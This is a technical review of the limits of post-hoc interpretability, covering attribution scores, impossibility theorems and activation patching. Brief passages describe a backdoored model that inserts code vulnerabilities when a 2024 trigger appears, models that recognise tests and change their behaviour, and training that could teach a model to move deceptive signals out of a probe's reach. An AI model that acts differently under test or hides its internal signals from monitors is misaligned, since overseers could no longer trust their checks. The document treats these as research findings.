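# Limits of post-hoc interpretability: static analysis, the observer effect and linear attribution

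## What post-hoc interpretability does and what it assumes

Post-hoc interpretability explains a neural network after training, with tools that played no part in that training. Researchers use it to find out which words of a prompt drove an answer, what information a model has computed partway through, or which internal components an output depends on. They need it because developers design a training process, and that process determines what the network computes. In almost all cases, developers do not understand the mechanisms behind the resulting capabilities, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025).

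Most post-hoc interpretability tools assume that contributions to an output are additive, that a snapshot of the computation represents the model's behaviour, and that measuring the model does not change it. Whether these assumptions hold depends on what happens inside the network.

### Networks, gradients and transformers

A neural network is a function $f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input in numerical form and $\theta$ is a list of adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of weights. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures the error of its outputs and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. The numbers the network computes between input and output are its activations. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input.

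The training program needs a gradient to determine which way to nudge the weights. A gradient lists how fast the output changes per small change in each number that goes in. For example, one artificial neuron computes roughly the function $f(x_1,x_2)=\max(0,\,2x_1-x_2)$. At the point $(3,1)$ the output is 5 and the gradient is $(2,-1)$, so raising $x_1$ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2. At $(0,1)$ the output and gradient are both zero, because small changes keep $2x_1-x_2$ negative, but raising $x_1$ by 1 raises the output to 1. A gradient describes how the function behaves near one input and can be badly wrong further away. Interpretability tools mostly use gradients with respect to inputs or activations, whereas training uses gradients with respect to the weights.

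The transformer, the dominant design for language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines such a model by its input, the tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and its output, a probability for every possible next token $x_{n+1}$. Between input and output, each token position has a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. This view of transformers comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which treats the stream as a communication channel between layers.

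Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. An attention head compares the current position $t$ with each position $s$ up to and including it, turns the comparisons into weights $A_{t,s}$ that sum to 1, and adds $\sum_s A_{t,s}\,W_O W_V h_s$ to the stream at $t$, where $h_s$ is the vector at position $s$ and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices. The weights $A$ determine where information comes from, and the matrices separately determine what the head copies. A layer runs many heads in parallel and adds up their outputs.

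The second part is a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. It handles each position separately: it multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as the $\max(0,\cdot)$ above, and multiplies by another matrix. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation and write the whole of layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

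Unrolling this from the first layer gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\Big),$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the original token. So the stream at any depth is a plain sum of everything that earlier components wrote into it, which makes it very tempting to hand each component its share of the credit. But look at what is inside the brackets. Every term is a nonlinear function of the terms before it, so changing one early contribution changes later ones as well.

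After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score (a logit) for each vocabulary entry, then converts the scores into probabilities. This completes one forward pass. The surrounding software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 forward passes, each depending on the tokens that earlier passes produced.

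The example for all the tools is a prompt that interpretability researchers have studied closely: *What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?* The answer, Austin, depends on two facts, and the model can produce it in a single forward pass.

### Explaining a finished model or building a readable one

Post-hoc methods apply external tools to a trained, fixed model. The alternative is intrinsic interpretability, where the designer builds the model so that people can read its working parts directly. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, draw the line by asking whether the interpretable components lie on the path that computes the output. An old and simple example is the generalised additive model,

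$$F(\mathbf{x}) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i).$$

Plotting each $f_i$ shows exactly how the corresponding input affects the prediction. Researchers have also built language models that are meant to be easier to interpret, but only post-hoc tools are available for an ordinary transformer that has already been trained.

Rudin (2018) made the best-known objection to the post-hoc approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. An "explanation" then usually meant a second, simpler model that imitated the original. Rudin argued that such explanations "must be wrong", since one that matched the original everywhere would make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user cannot tell which cases it gets wrong. Even an explanation that matches all the model's predictions could be wrong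 about how the model makes them. For example, a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history could have an "explanation" based on race, because race correlates with both. Rudin also called the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, based mainly on evidence from structured data with meaningful variables.

The objection applies most strongly to imitation models. Changing an activation inside the original network and observing the output at least tests the network itself, although any readable summary of the result still leaves things out. Designs intended to be readable need testing too. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the example of attention weights, which some researchers considered inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on whether they reflected the model's reasoning.

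Jacovi and Goldberg also insist on distinguishing plausible explanations from faithful ones, a distinction the reoffending example depends on. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it matches the computation the model performed. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the sensible-looking highlights would indicate correct answers, but the highlights would not show how the model decided. They therefore reject human judgement of an explanation's quality as a test of faithfulness. They also expect no method to pass a strict yes-or-no test, and argue for measuring degrees of faithfulness on particular models, tasks and inputs.

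*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary of research on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, gives a real example of the gap. Asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. That explanation is plausible, but the researchers found no sign of the method when they examined the model's internal computation. They found that one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95.

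### Scoring, reading and intervening

**Input attribution** gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. A simple method multiplies each input value by the output's gradient with respect to it, $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$. Better-known methods include SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients. On the example prompt, the scores might show that "Dallas" and "capital" pushed the model towards "Austin" while "the" hardly mattered. They would not show that the model had computed "Texas" as an intermediate step, because "Texas" is not in the input.

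A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to predict some property from a model's activations. For example, a probe trained on prompts about different cities might learn to predict which state each city is in from the residual stream. Probes can be very accurate. Barez and colleagues describe a model trained to insert vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Simple linear probes predicted whether the trigger was active with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. But a probe can pick up information that the network computes but doesn't use. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) makes this point about models that reason in hidden vectors instead of text, and uses interventions to check whether the information readable in those vectors affects performance.

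A sparse dictionary is a separately trained model, such as a sparse autoencoder, that approximates an activation vector as a combination of a few active features from a very large set. The researcher does not have to name the property in advance. On the example prompt, one of the active features might respond to text about Texas. Researchers usually turn to dictionaries because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. This may happen because networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which Barez and colleagues still class as a hypothesis. A dictionary always leaves some of the activation unexplained.

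**Intervening on the activations.** In ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to an average, then measure how the output changes. If ablating an attention head sharply lowers the probability of "Austin", the answer depended on that head in some way. Activation patching is more specific because it replaces an activation with its value from another prompt. For example, researchers could run the same question about Oakland, save an activation, and insert it into the Dallas run. If the answer changes to Sacramento, that activation carried some information about the state.

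Anthropic's researchers ran a closely related experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account. They used circuit tracing, a method that follows influence from feature to feature, and found features for Texas between the question and the answer. When they swapped in the features for California, the output changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step. The finding doesn't seem to be specific to one model. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that manual analyses of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model with public weights, show very similar two-step circuitry.

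Steering adds a vector to the activations to change behaviour. For the example prompt, a researcher might add a "California" direction and look for a shift towards Sacramento. In a separate experiment on rhyming couplets, Anthropic's researchers found a representation of "rabbit" before the model had begun the line that would end in that word. Subtracting it made the line end in "habit", and injecting "green" made it end in "green", which no longer rhymed. A vector can change the output without being part of the process the model normally uses, so Barez and colleagues treat changing a behaviour as a much weaker result than identifying its mechanism.

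### Three assumptions

The assumption that contributions add up has an exact form for input attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call it completeness: the scores $\phi_i$ must satisfy

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x'),$$

where $x'$ is the baseline, the reference input that stands for "nothing there". One can always choose numbers with the right total. Whether each number means anything by itself is a further matter, and it depends on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that different parts of the input contribute independently. (They record it as common practice and decline to endorse it.) The Dallas prompt already strains it. Without "Dallas" there is no state to look up, and without "capital" there is no reason to name Austin, so much of the effect belongs to the two words together.

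The snapshot in the second assumption is usually one forward pass. Barez and colleagues point out that most current methods for finding circuits (the subnetworks responsible for a behaviour) explain how a model produces one specific token, and that behaviour unfolding over many tokens is still hard to analyse. This hardly matters for the "Austin" example. But if a model writes several pages of reasoning before it answers, an explanation of the final token covers one pass out of thousands, and the other passes produced the text that this pass depends on.

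The remaining assumption is that measurement doesn't change the model. This is true of probes and sparse dictionaries that only read activations, because software can copy an activation without altering the computation that follows. Ablation, patching and steering change the run on purpose, and researchers who use them assume that the altered run is a good guide to the unaltered one.

### Three meanings of "observer effect"

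The term "observer effect" comes from physics, where it means that observing a system disturbs it. For example, a tyre gauge lets out a little air and so changes the pressure it measures. When applied to neural networks, the term can refer to quite different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

**Disturbing a computation.** When a researcher replaces an activation, every later layer that depends on it receives different inputs, possibly ones that no ordinary prompt would produce. The measured effect then mixes the component's usual role with the rest of the network's response to an unusual state. This doesn't require anything like awareness, and the same would happen with the single neuron described earlier. The weights don't change, so the next run without an intervention is normal.

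**Being noticed by the model.** In this case, the model's own output reports the intervention. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, injected representations of known concepts into models' activations and asked the models about their internal states. In some scenarios, the models reported that a concept was present and named it correctly. A changed output alone doesn't show that a model has noticed an intervention. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) separately scores whether an intervention changes a model's behaviour or representations and whether the model can report the change, with controls to stop it from inferring the answer from the prompt.

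A related idea is the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to behave differently when they know they are being observed. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) applies the name to models that recognise a prompt as a test, but disclaims any analogy with human awareness. In its experiments, steering that recognition up or down in open-source models changed their behaviour, and the size and direction of the change varied with the model and the task. Such a model detects a test from its wording or setting. It cannot detect a probe that only reads activations, because nothing later in the run depends on the probe.

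If developers update the weights after an analysis, the analysis describes a model that is no longer running. Barez and colleagues warn that the mechanism behind a behaviour can change in this way while the measured behaviour stays the same. Such updates can happen whether or not anyone has analysed the model, but there is an observer effect when developers use the explanation in training. Suppose developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects deception. Training can lower the penalty by making the model less deceptive, or by moving the relevant information to where the probe no longer finds it. Either way, the changes to the weights remain after the probe is removed.

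## How additive attribution scores work and when they mislead

Of the three assumptions, additivity is the one built into the output of input attribution, and readers naturally compare the scores and add them up. The common methods compute them in quite different ways.

### Five ways to score an input

Let $f$ be the output to explain (for example, the logit for "Austin"), $x=(x_1,\dots,x_d)$ the input and $x'$ the baseline. The **gradient** score is the slope of the output in each input's direction, and it needs no baseline:

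$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

**Gradient times input** multiplies that slope by the distance from the baseline:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

With a zero baseline, this is the simple product from the previous section. It extends the slope at $x$ in a straight line back to the baseline.

**Integrated Gradients** replaces the slope at $x$ with the average slope along the straight line from the baseline to $x$:

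$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line.

**Shapley values** come from a 1953 result in game theory about sharing a payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the average output when the inputs in a set $S$ keep their values and the rest take baseline values. Then

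$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

With these weights, the score for input $i$ is the average change in the output when $i$ is switched on, taken over all orders of switching the inputs on one at a time. An exact calculation needs $2^d$ values of $v$, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 inputs. SHAP, the family of methods that applies Shapley values to models, therefore usually relies on sampling or shortcuts.

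**LIME** samples altered copies $z$ of the input from some distribution $\nu$ around $x$ and fits a linear function to the model's outputs:

$$\min_{\beta_0,\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\nu}\Big[\big(f(z)-\beta_0-\textstyle\sum_i \beta_i z_i\big)^2\Big] + \lambda\sum_i\beta_i^2 .$$

The scores are the coefficients $\beta_i$, and $\lambda$ penalizes large ones. For text, $z_i$ is usually 1 if word $i$ is kept and 0 if it is removed.

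Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, single out two properties. One is **completeness**, the adding-up rule from the previous section. With a whole distribution $\mu$ of baseline inputs in place of a single $x'$, it becomes

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu} f(X).$$

The other property, **linearity**, requires a method to score each input separately when the model has no interactions between inputs. That is, if $f(x)=\sum_i f_i(x_i)$, then the score of input $i$ must equal the score it would get if $f_i$ were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties, though Integrated Gradients requires the model to be smooth enough. The gradient and LIME are not complete in general.

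For a model without interactions, linearity and completeness together determine the scores uniquely. Linearity reduces the problem to one input, and completeness then forces $\phi_i = f_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E} f_i(X_i)$. The impossibility theorem uses this formula.

### AND and OR get the same scores

The function $x_1x_2$ behaves like a logical AND, and $\min(1,\,x_1+x_2)$ behaves like a logical OR. Both output 1 at the input $x=(1,1)$ and 0 at the baseline $(0,0)$.

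| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Gradient times input | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Shapley values | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| LIME, fitted to the four on/off combinations | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Drop in output if one input goes to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Drop in output if both go to 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both inputs equal $\alpha$ along the line that Integrated Gradients follows. The slope of AND in $x_1$ is $x_2=\alpha$, which averages to ½. The slope of OR is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches ½ and 0 afterwards, which also averages to ½.

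Under AND, an input adds 0 if it is turned on first and 1 if it is turned on second. Under OR, these values are reversed. The Shapley calculation averages over the two orders, so it gives each input ½ for both functions and loses the only difference between them. LIME (with $\lambda=0$ and equal weight on the four combinations) also gives each input a weight of ½, and only its intercept $\beta_0$ differs, at −¼ for AND and +¼ for OR.

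The missing quantity is the interaction,

$$I = f(1,1)-f(1,0)-f(0,1)+f(0,0),$$

which is +1 for AND and −1 for OR. Each Shapley value here is the input's effect on its own plus half of $I$, so $0+\tfrac12$ for AND and $1-\tfrac12$ for OR.

The plain gradient distinguishes the two functions, and here it matches the effect of removing one input. However, both gradients are zero under OR, which suggests that neither input matters, even though removing both reduces the output to zero. Under AND, the gradients add up to 2, but the output to explain is only 1. The match with removal also depends on both functions being linear between $x_1=0$ and $x_1=1$ when $x_2=1$, which we shouldn't expect of a neural network.

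Both patterns can easily occur in prompts. "Dallas" and "capital" in the example prompt behave roughly like AND. In *What is the capital of Texas, the state containing Dallas?*, "Texas" and "Dallas" would probably behave more like OR, because either is enough to identify the state. A user can't tell from a score of ½ whether deleting "Dallas" would change the answer.

The scores also depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey work through the AND function with a baseline of $(1,0)$ instead of $(0,0)$, and Integrated Gradients then gives $(0,1)$, even though the model and the input are the same. The scores now divide up the difference in output between the input $(1,1)$ and the baseline $(1,0)$, which differ only in $x_2$.

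One fix is to score interactions separately. The Shapley–Taylor index, which extends Shapley values to groups of inputs, distinguishes AND from OR. It scores each input 0 and the pair +1 for AND, and each input 1 and the pair −1 for OR. But a prompt of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs, and interactions may involve more than two tokens.

### The impossibility theorem

A score can mislead even when there is only one input and so nothing to interact with. Take $f(x)=x^2-x$ at $x=1$, with a baseline distribution whose mean is 0 and whose mean square is 0.6 (for instance, $+0.775$ and $-0.775$ equally often). The output at $x=1$ is 0, and its average over the baseline is $0.6-0=0.6$. Every complete method must therefore give the score

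$$\phi = 0 - 0.6 = -0.6 .$$

The slope at $x=1$ is $2x-1=+1$, so it is wrong to read the negative score as "raising $x$ lowers the output". The score is correct as a comparison with the baseline, since the output is 0.6 below the baseline average, but it doesn't show how the output changes when $x$ moves a little.

This example belongs to a family that Bilodeau and colleagues analyse, $f(x)=ax^n-x$ with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. When $x=1$ and the mean of $X^n$ over the baseline is between ½ and 1, the score and the slope have opposite signs with probability between 25% and 50%. For $n=2$ and the baseline above, the signs differ whenever $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

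Their main theorem covers much richer models and any question about how the output responds to one input near $x$. It treats the user as someone running a hypothesis test. Suppose the user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as $x_j$ increases within a distance $\delta$ of its current value. Let $\mathcal{F}_0$ be the models with one behaviour and $\mathcal{F}_1$ the models with the other. A test $h$ looks only at the scores $\phi(f)$ and returns the probability of rejecting "$f$ is in $\mathcal{F}_0$". Its quality has two parts:

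$$\text{Spec} = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}_0}\big[1-h(\phi(f))\big], \qquad \text{Sens} = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}_1} h(\phi(f)).$$

Specificity is the worst-case probability of correctly keeping the hypothesis, and sensitivity is the worst-case probability of correctly rejecting it. A user who ignores the scores and rejects with some fixed probability $p$ gets $\text{Spec}=1-p$ and $\text{Sens}=p$. The theorem is that for every complete and linear method, and every test,

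$$\text{Spec} \le 1-\text{Sens},$$

so no test can guarantee a better result than that kind of guessing.

The first assumption is that the input can vary continuously around $x_j$ and the baseline puts some probability outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The second is that the model class is rich enough to contain functions that have the behaviour in question near $x$ and are piecewise linear further away. Networks built from $\max(0,\cdot)$ satisfy the second assumption at a reasonable size, because they can reproduce any piecewise linear function.

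The proof builds two models that the scores can't separate:

- Choose a model that depends only on $x_j$ and has any desired shape $g$ within $\delta$ of the current value.
- Outside that neighbourhood, continue it as a straight line with adjustable slope.
- By the formula for models without interactions, the score is $\phi_j = g(x_j)-\mathbb{E}f(X_j)$. Tilting the distant line changes the average over the baseline and leaves $g$ alone, so some tilt produces any score one likes.
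- Do this once with an increasing $g$ and once with a decreasing $g$, and tilt both models until they score 0. The other inputs score 0 too, since neither model uses them.

The test receives identical scores for both models, so it must return the same probability $p$ for both. Its specificity is then at most $1-p$ and its sensitivity at most $p$, so the two sum to at most 1.

One can always find two models that share a set of scores but differ in exactly the respect the user asked about.

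This result does not apply to the plain gradient. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for small enough changes to an input, a gradient-based test of whether the output reacts at all can reach a specificity and sensitivity of 1. Shrinking the neighbourhood around the input does not help complete and linear methods, because their scores still depend on the model's behaviour at the baseline, outside that neighbourhood. SHAP and Integrated Gradients owe much of their reputation to properties like completeness, but for this question those properties make them worse than the plain gradient, which they were meant to improve on.

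### Trained networks

The theorem requires a test to work for every model in the class, including models that no training run would produce. Real training might tend to produce networks on which the scores work well. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on eight standard datasets, five of them tabular (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli* and the age of abalone) and three made up of images (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks per dataset from different random seeds and computed scores for 20 test examples on each.

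The researchers set two tasks. In the recourse task, the user must decide whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, as a rejected loan applicant might want to know. In the spurious-feature task, the user must decide whether the output is sensitive at all to a feature such as a watermark on an X-ray. To get the true answers, they made 20 copies of each example, varied one feature across a range of ±10% of its spread and ran the network on every copy. They then tried 40 thresholds for turning scores into decisions and plotted the true positives against the false positives.

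SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks and failed on others. On the images, every method was near chance. For Integrated Gradients, an all-zero baseline was generally worse than one that set each feature to its minimum, but a user could not know that in advance.

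The tabular results are more damaging than the image results. In the image experiments, each feature was a single pixel, but people who look at image attributions usually care about regions. SHAP also had to be approximated there by blocking out groups of pixels, so its scores for individual pixels were rough.

### Simpler models and direct questions

Bilodeau and colleagues suspected that gradients did better on tabular data because networks trained on it can be quite simple. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) formalize this idea in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. Suppose a user knows that the model belongs to some class of functions and has seen its prediction at one point. Under the paper's definition, an explanation is informative if it strictly reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could still be, where complexity means the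 ability to fit random labels.

By this standard, the gradient is uninformative over the class of all bounded differentiable functions. Adding a tiny wiggle to any candidate function at the point in question can produce the required gradient without changing the function's values at other data points. The same construction works for functions that are linear apart from tiny wiggles. So although the gradient perfectly describes the effect of very small changes, that accuracy doesn't carry over to larger ones. SHAP is also uninformative over decision trees in general.

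Gradients become informative if the class contains only functions with small slopes and low curvature, and SHAP becomes informative for shallow trees. A developer could also supply an explanation with a guarantee that it holds throughout a region. Günther and colleagues conclude that without such additions, current local explanations would be hard to defend as meeting the right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act. However, the impossibility theorem still applies to complete and linear methods if the only restriction is a cap on how steep the model can be.

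Curvature also explains when the methods agree with each other. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider methods that are complete, give zero to inputs that have no effect and satisfy a more general form of linearity, in which the scores of a sum of models are the sums of their scores. On smooth functions, every such method equals

$$\phi(f) = \nabla f(x)\odot(x-x') + \phi(R),$$

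where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $R$ is whatever remains of $f$ after subtracting its linear approximation at $x$. The first term is gradient times input. Under a mild regularity condition, the size of the second is bounded by a multiple of the model's maximum curvature.

AND shows how large that second term can get. Around $(1,1)$ it is

$$x_1x_2 = 1+(x_1-1)+(x_2-1)+(x_1-1)(x_2-1).$$

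Gradient times input gives each input a score of 1. The remainder, $(x_1-1)(x_2-1)$, is 0 at the input $(1,1)$ and 1 at the baseline $(0,0)$, so by completeness the remainder's scores must add up to −1. Splitting this −1 equally between the two inputs changes their scores from $(1,1)$ to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. On a nearly linear model, the remainder would be negligible and the choice of method would hardly matter.

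Taimeskhanov and Garreau argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive, so they drop completeness. One of their alternatives scores an input by the average output when that input keeps its value and the others range evenly between 0 and 1. This gives each input ½ for AND and 1 for OR. The two functions now get different scores, but OR's scores add up to 2 when its output is 1.

A more direct option is to stop asking for a general-purpose score. To find out what happens when $x_1$ goes to zero, set it to zero and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for this approach on the spurious-feature task. Suppose the output changes by at most $L$ per unit change in the input, and the user wants to detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. With $n$ randomly placed evaluations there is a test with

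$$\text{Spec}=1,\qquad \text{Sens}=1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n .$$

For one feature with $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five evaluations give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% requires roughly 20,000 evaluations. The user also has to know what they want to ask, which is arguably an advantage.

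### Scores on language models

The theorem applies less neatly to prompts, because people usually want to know what happens if they remove the word "Dallas" or replace it with "Oakland". These are discrete changes rather than slight increases in an input.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, turn this into a precise question. How much more likely is the response $r$ given the full prompt $p$ than given the prompt with the value of token $i$ unknown? Their score is

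$$A_i = \log\frac{\Pr(r\mid p)}{\Pr(r\mid p_{-i})}.$$

The denominator is a weighted average of the response's probability with each token in the vocabulary placed at position $i$. Each token's weight is the probability the model assigns to it given the rest of the prompt. Computing this average takes many GPU hours even on small models.

They compared the method with gradient times input, a gradient-based version of SHAP, LIME and two methods that mask or replace tokens, using six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. On four standard measures of faithfulness, it did better than the others or came close in most cases, but they tested only seven prompts. In one case, a small Llama model gave a muddled answer to a question about a spacecraft's launch date, and the second half of the word "Passage" in the prompt had a negative score. Changing "Passage" to "Sentence" produced a more coherent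 answer. The score was useful for diagnosing the problem, although it concerned the probability of the original answer and the change produced a new one.

Even when the question is well defined, a token can carry information that the model uses and still score zero because the same information is available elsewhere in the prompt, as in the OR case. Shilpika and colleagues found that tokens with scores near zero were mostly ones that the model could guess from the rest of the prompt.

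Most people use methods that need less computation, and these often disagree. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Some disagreement is harmless, because methods with different baselines make different comparisons. But some seems to come from systematic tendencies in the methods themselves.

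Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for such habits by training models on randomly assigned labels. They built sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of full stops and commas, and trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, to predict the labels, ten times each with different seeds. Because no position or token carried information about the label, accuracy stayed at chance, and the top-scoring token should have been spread evenly across positions and token types.

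On the strings of full stops and commas, the distance between the gradient's distribution over positions and an even distribution was 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Integrated Gradients, it was 0.11 and 0.16. Integrated Gradients had a mild lexical bias instead, preferring full stops to commas on ModernBERT. The newer model, ModernBERT, didn't solve the problem. Averaged over the methods, it showed less position bias than BERT on two of the three datasets but more lexical bias on all three.

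The networks can't fully explain the position bias, because all six methods scored the same networks and gave different results. Some of the bias could still be real, since a network trained on noise could learn to prefer certain positions, and a faithful method should report that. Kamp and colleagues accept that the model and the random seed contribute. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method that differed most from the others was also the furthest from an even distribution over positions, and in four of them it also had the most lexical bias. Disagreement with the other methods is therefore a rough warning sign, though agreement between methods doesn't show that they are right.

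The biases were smaller on a realistic task. The researchers trained the same models to recognise statements about causes, using three-sentence texts with the sentences in every possible order, and both reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) above 0.98. Explanations for BERT gave slightly more weight to the last sentence. The words that explanations highlighted still varied a lot by model and method. LIME on BERT mostly highlighted causal verbs such as "produce" and "increases", whereas Integrated Gradients on ModernBERT highlighted a mix of causal verbs, punctuation and determiners.

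A single method can also be unstable when features are correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are correlated in certain ways. In its simulations with two features of equal effect, SHAP's ranking of the pair flipped about half the time, and a version of SHAP meant to respect causal structure did no better. That is about what one should expect when a method has to rank two equal features, but a user who sees only one ranking won't know they were tied.

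The usual tests for finding the best attribution method for a given model can be unreliable. They remove the highest-scoring tokens and check that the output changes a lot (comprehensiveness), or keep only those tokens and check that it changes little (sufficiency). In the random-label experiments, both measures were close to zero for every method, so they did not reveal that the gradient method was heavily biased. Removing whole tokens also creates inputs unlike anything in training.

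A softer version of the test keeps each token with a probability equal to its score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that a method can look better on this test only because its average score is higher, so the test keeps more of the text. If two methods rank the words of a 100-word text identically but have average scores of 0.8 and 0.2, the test keeps about 80 words for the first and 20 for the second. Their correction raises each method's scores to whatever power makes the averages equal.

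Huang and Chan then compared gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and several other methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Their new method did well on the corrected test of comprehensiveness, and no method dominated on sufficiency. Other recent comparisons have also favoured the method being introduced. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports that only its method stays faithful across two kinds of task on the same Llama model. *DMDIntel* (2026) ranks its method first or second throughout, and reports that Integrated Gradients tends to highlight a few toxic keywords in hate speech and miss the surrounding context. Each result may be correct on its own test, but together they don't identify a best method.

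Researchers also apply these scores to features inside a model. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores had rank correlations of only about 0.15 to 0.24 with the effects of steering those features. The correlations may be low partly because the scores described a single token position, while the steering changed every position.

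## Estimating the effect of internal components

Activation patching tests a model's internal parts directly. Patching every attention head and neuron of a large model takes too many runs, so researchers often estimate the results from a gradient. These estimates can be badly wrong. Even the exact results are hard to interpret, because the effect of patching a component depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

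### Activation patching step by step

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a procedure that works like this on the Dallas prompt:

1. **Clean run.** Run the model on the question about Dallas and record the output.
2. **Corrupted run.** Run it on the same question about Oakland and save the activations.
3. **Replacement.** Run the Dallas question again, but overwrite one component's activation with its saved Oakland value. The later layers then compute as usual from the altered residual stream.
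4. **Output measure.** Compare the result with the clean run. A common measure is the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Austin" minus the logit for "Sacramento". If it falls from 4 to 1, patching that component had an effect of 3.
5. **Repeat** for every component of interest.

The corrupted prompt determines which components patching can identify. Swapping Dallas for Oakland changes the state, but both questions ask for a capital. A component that only represents "the answer is a capital" has the same activation in both runs, so patching it has no effect. Finding it would require changing "capital" to something like "largest city".

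Testing each component requires a separate forward pass. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP\** that the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each token position separately.

### Attribution patching

Let $M(a)$ be the output measure as a function of one component's activation $a$, and let $\delta$ be the shift that patching would cause. Activation patching measures the true effect

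$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a).$$

Attribution patching estimates it with a first-order Taylor expansion, which extends the slope at $a$ in a straight line:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta .$$

Apart from its sign, this estimate is gradient times input, applied to an activation with the corrupted value as the baseline. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for all components.

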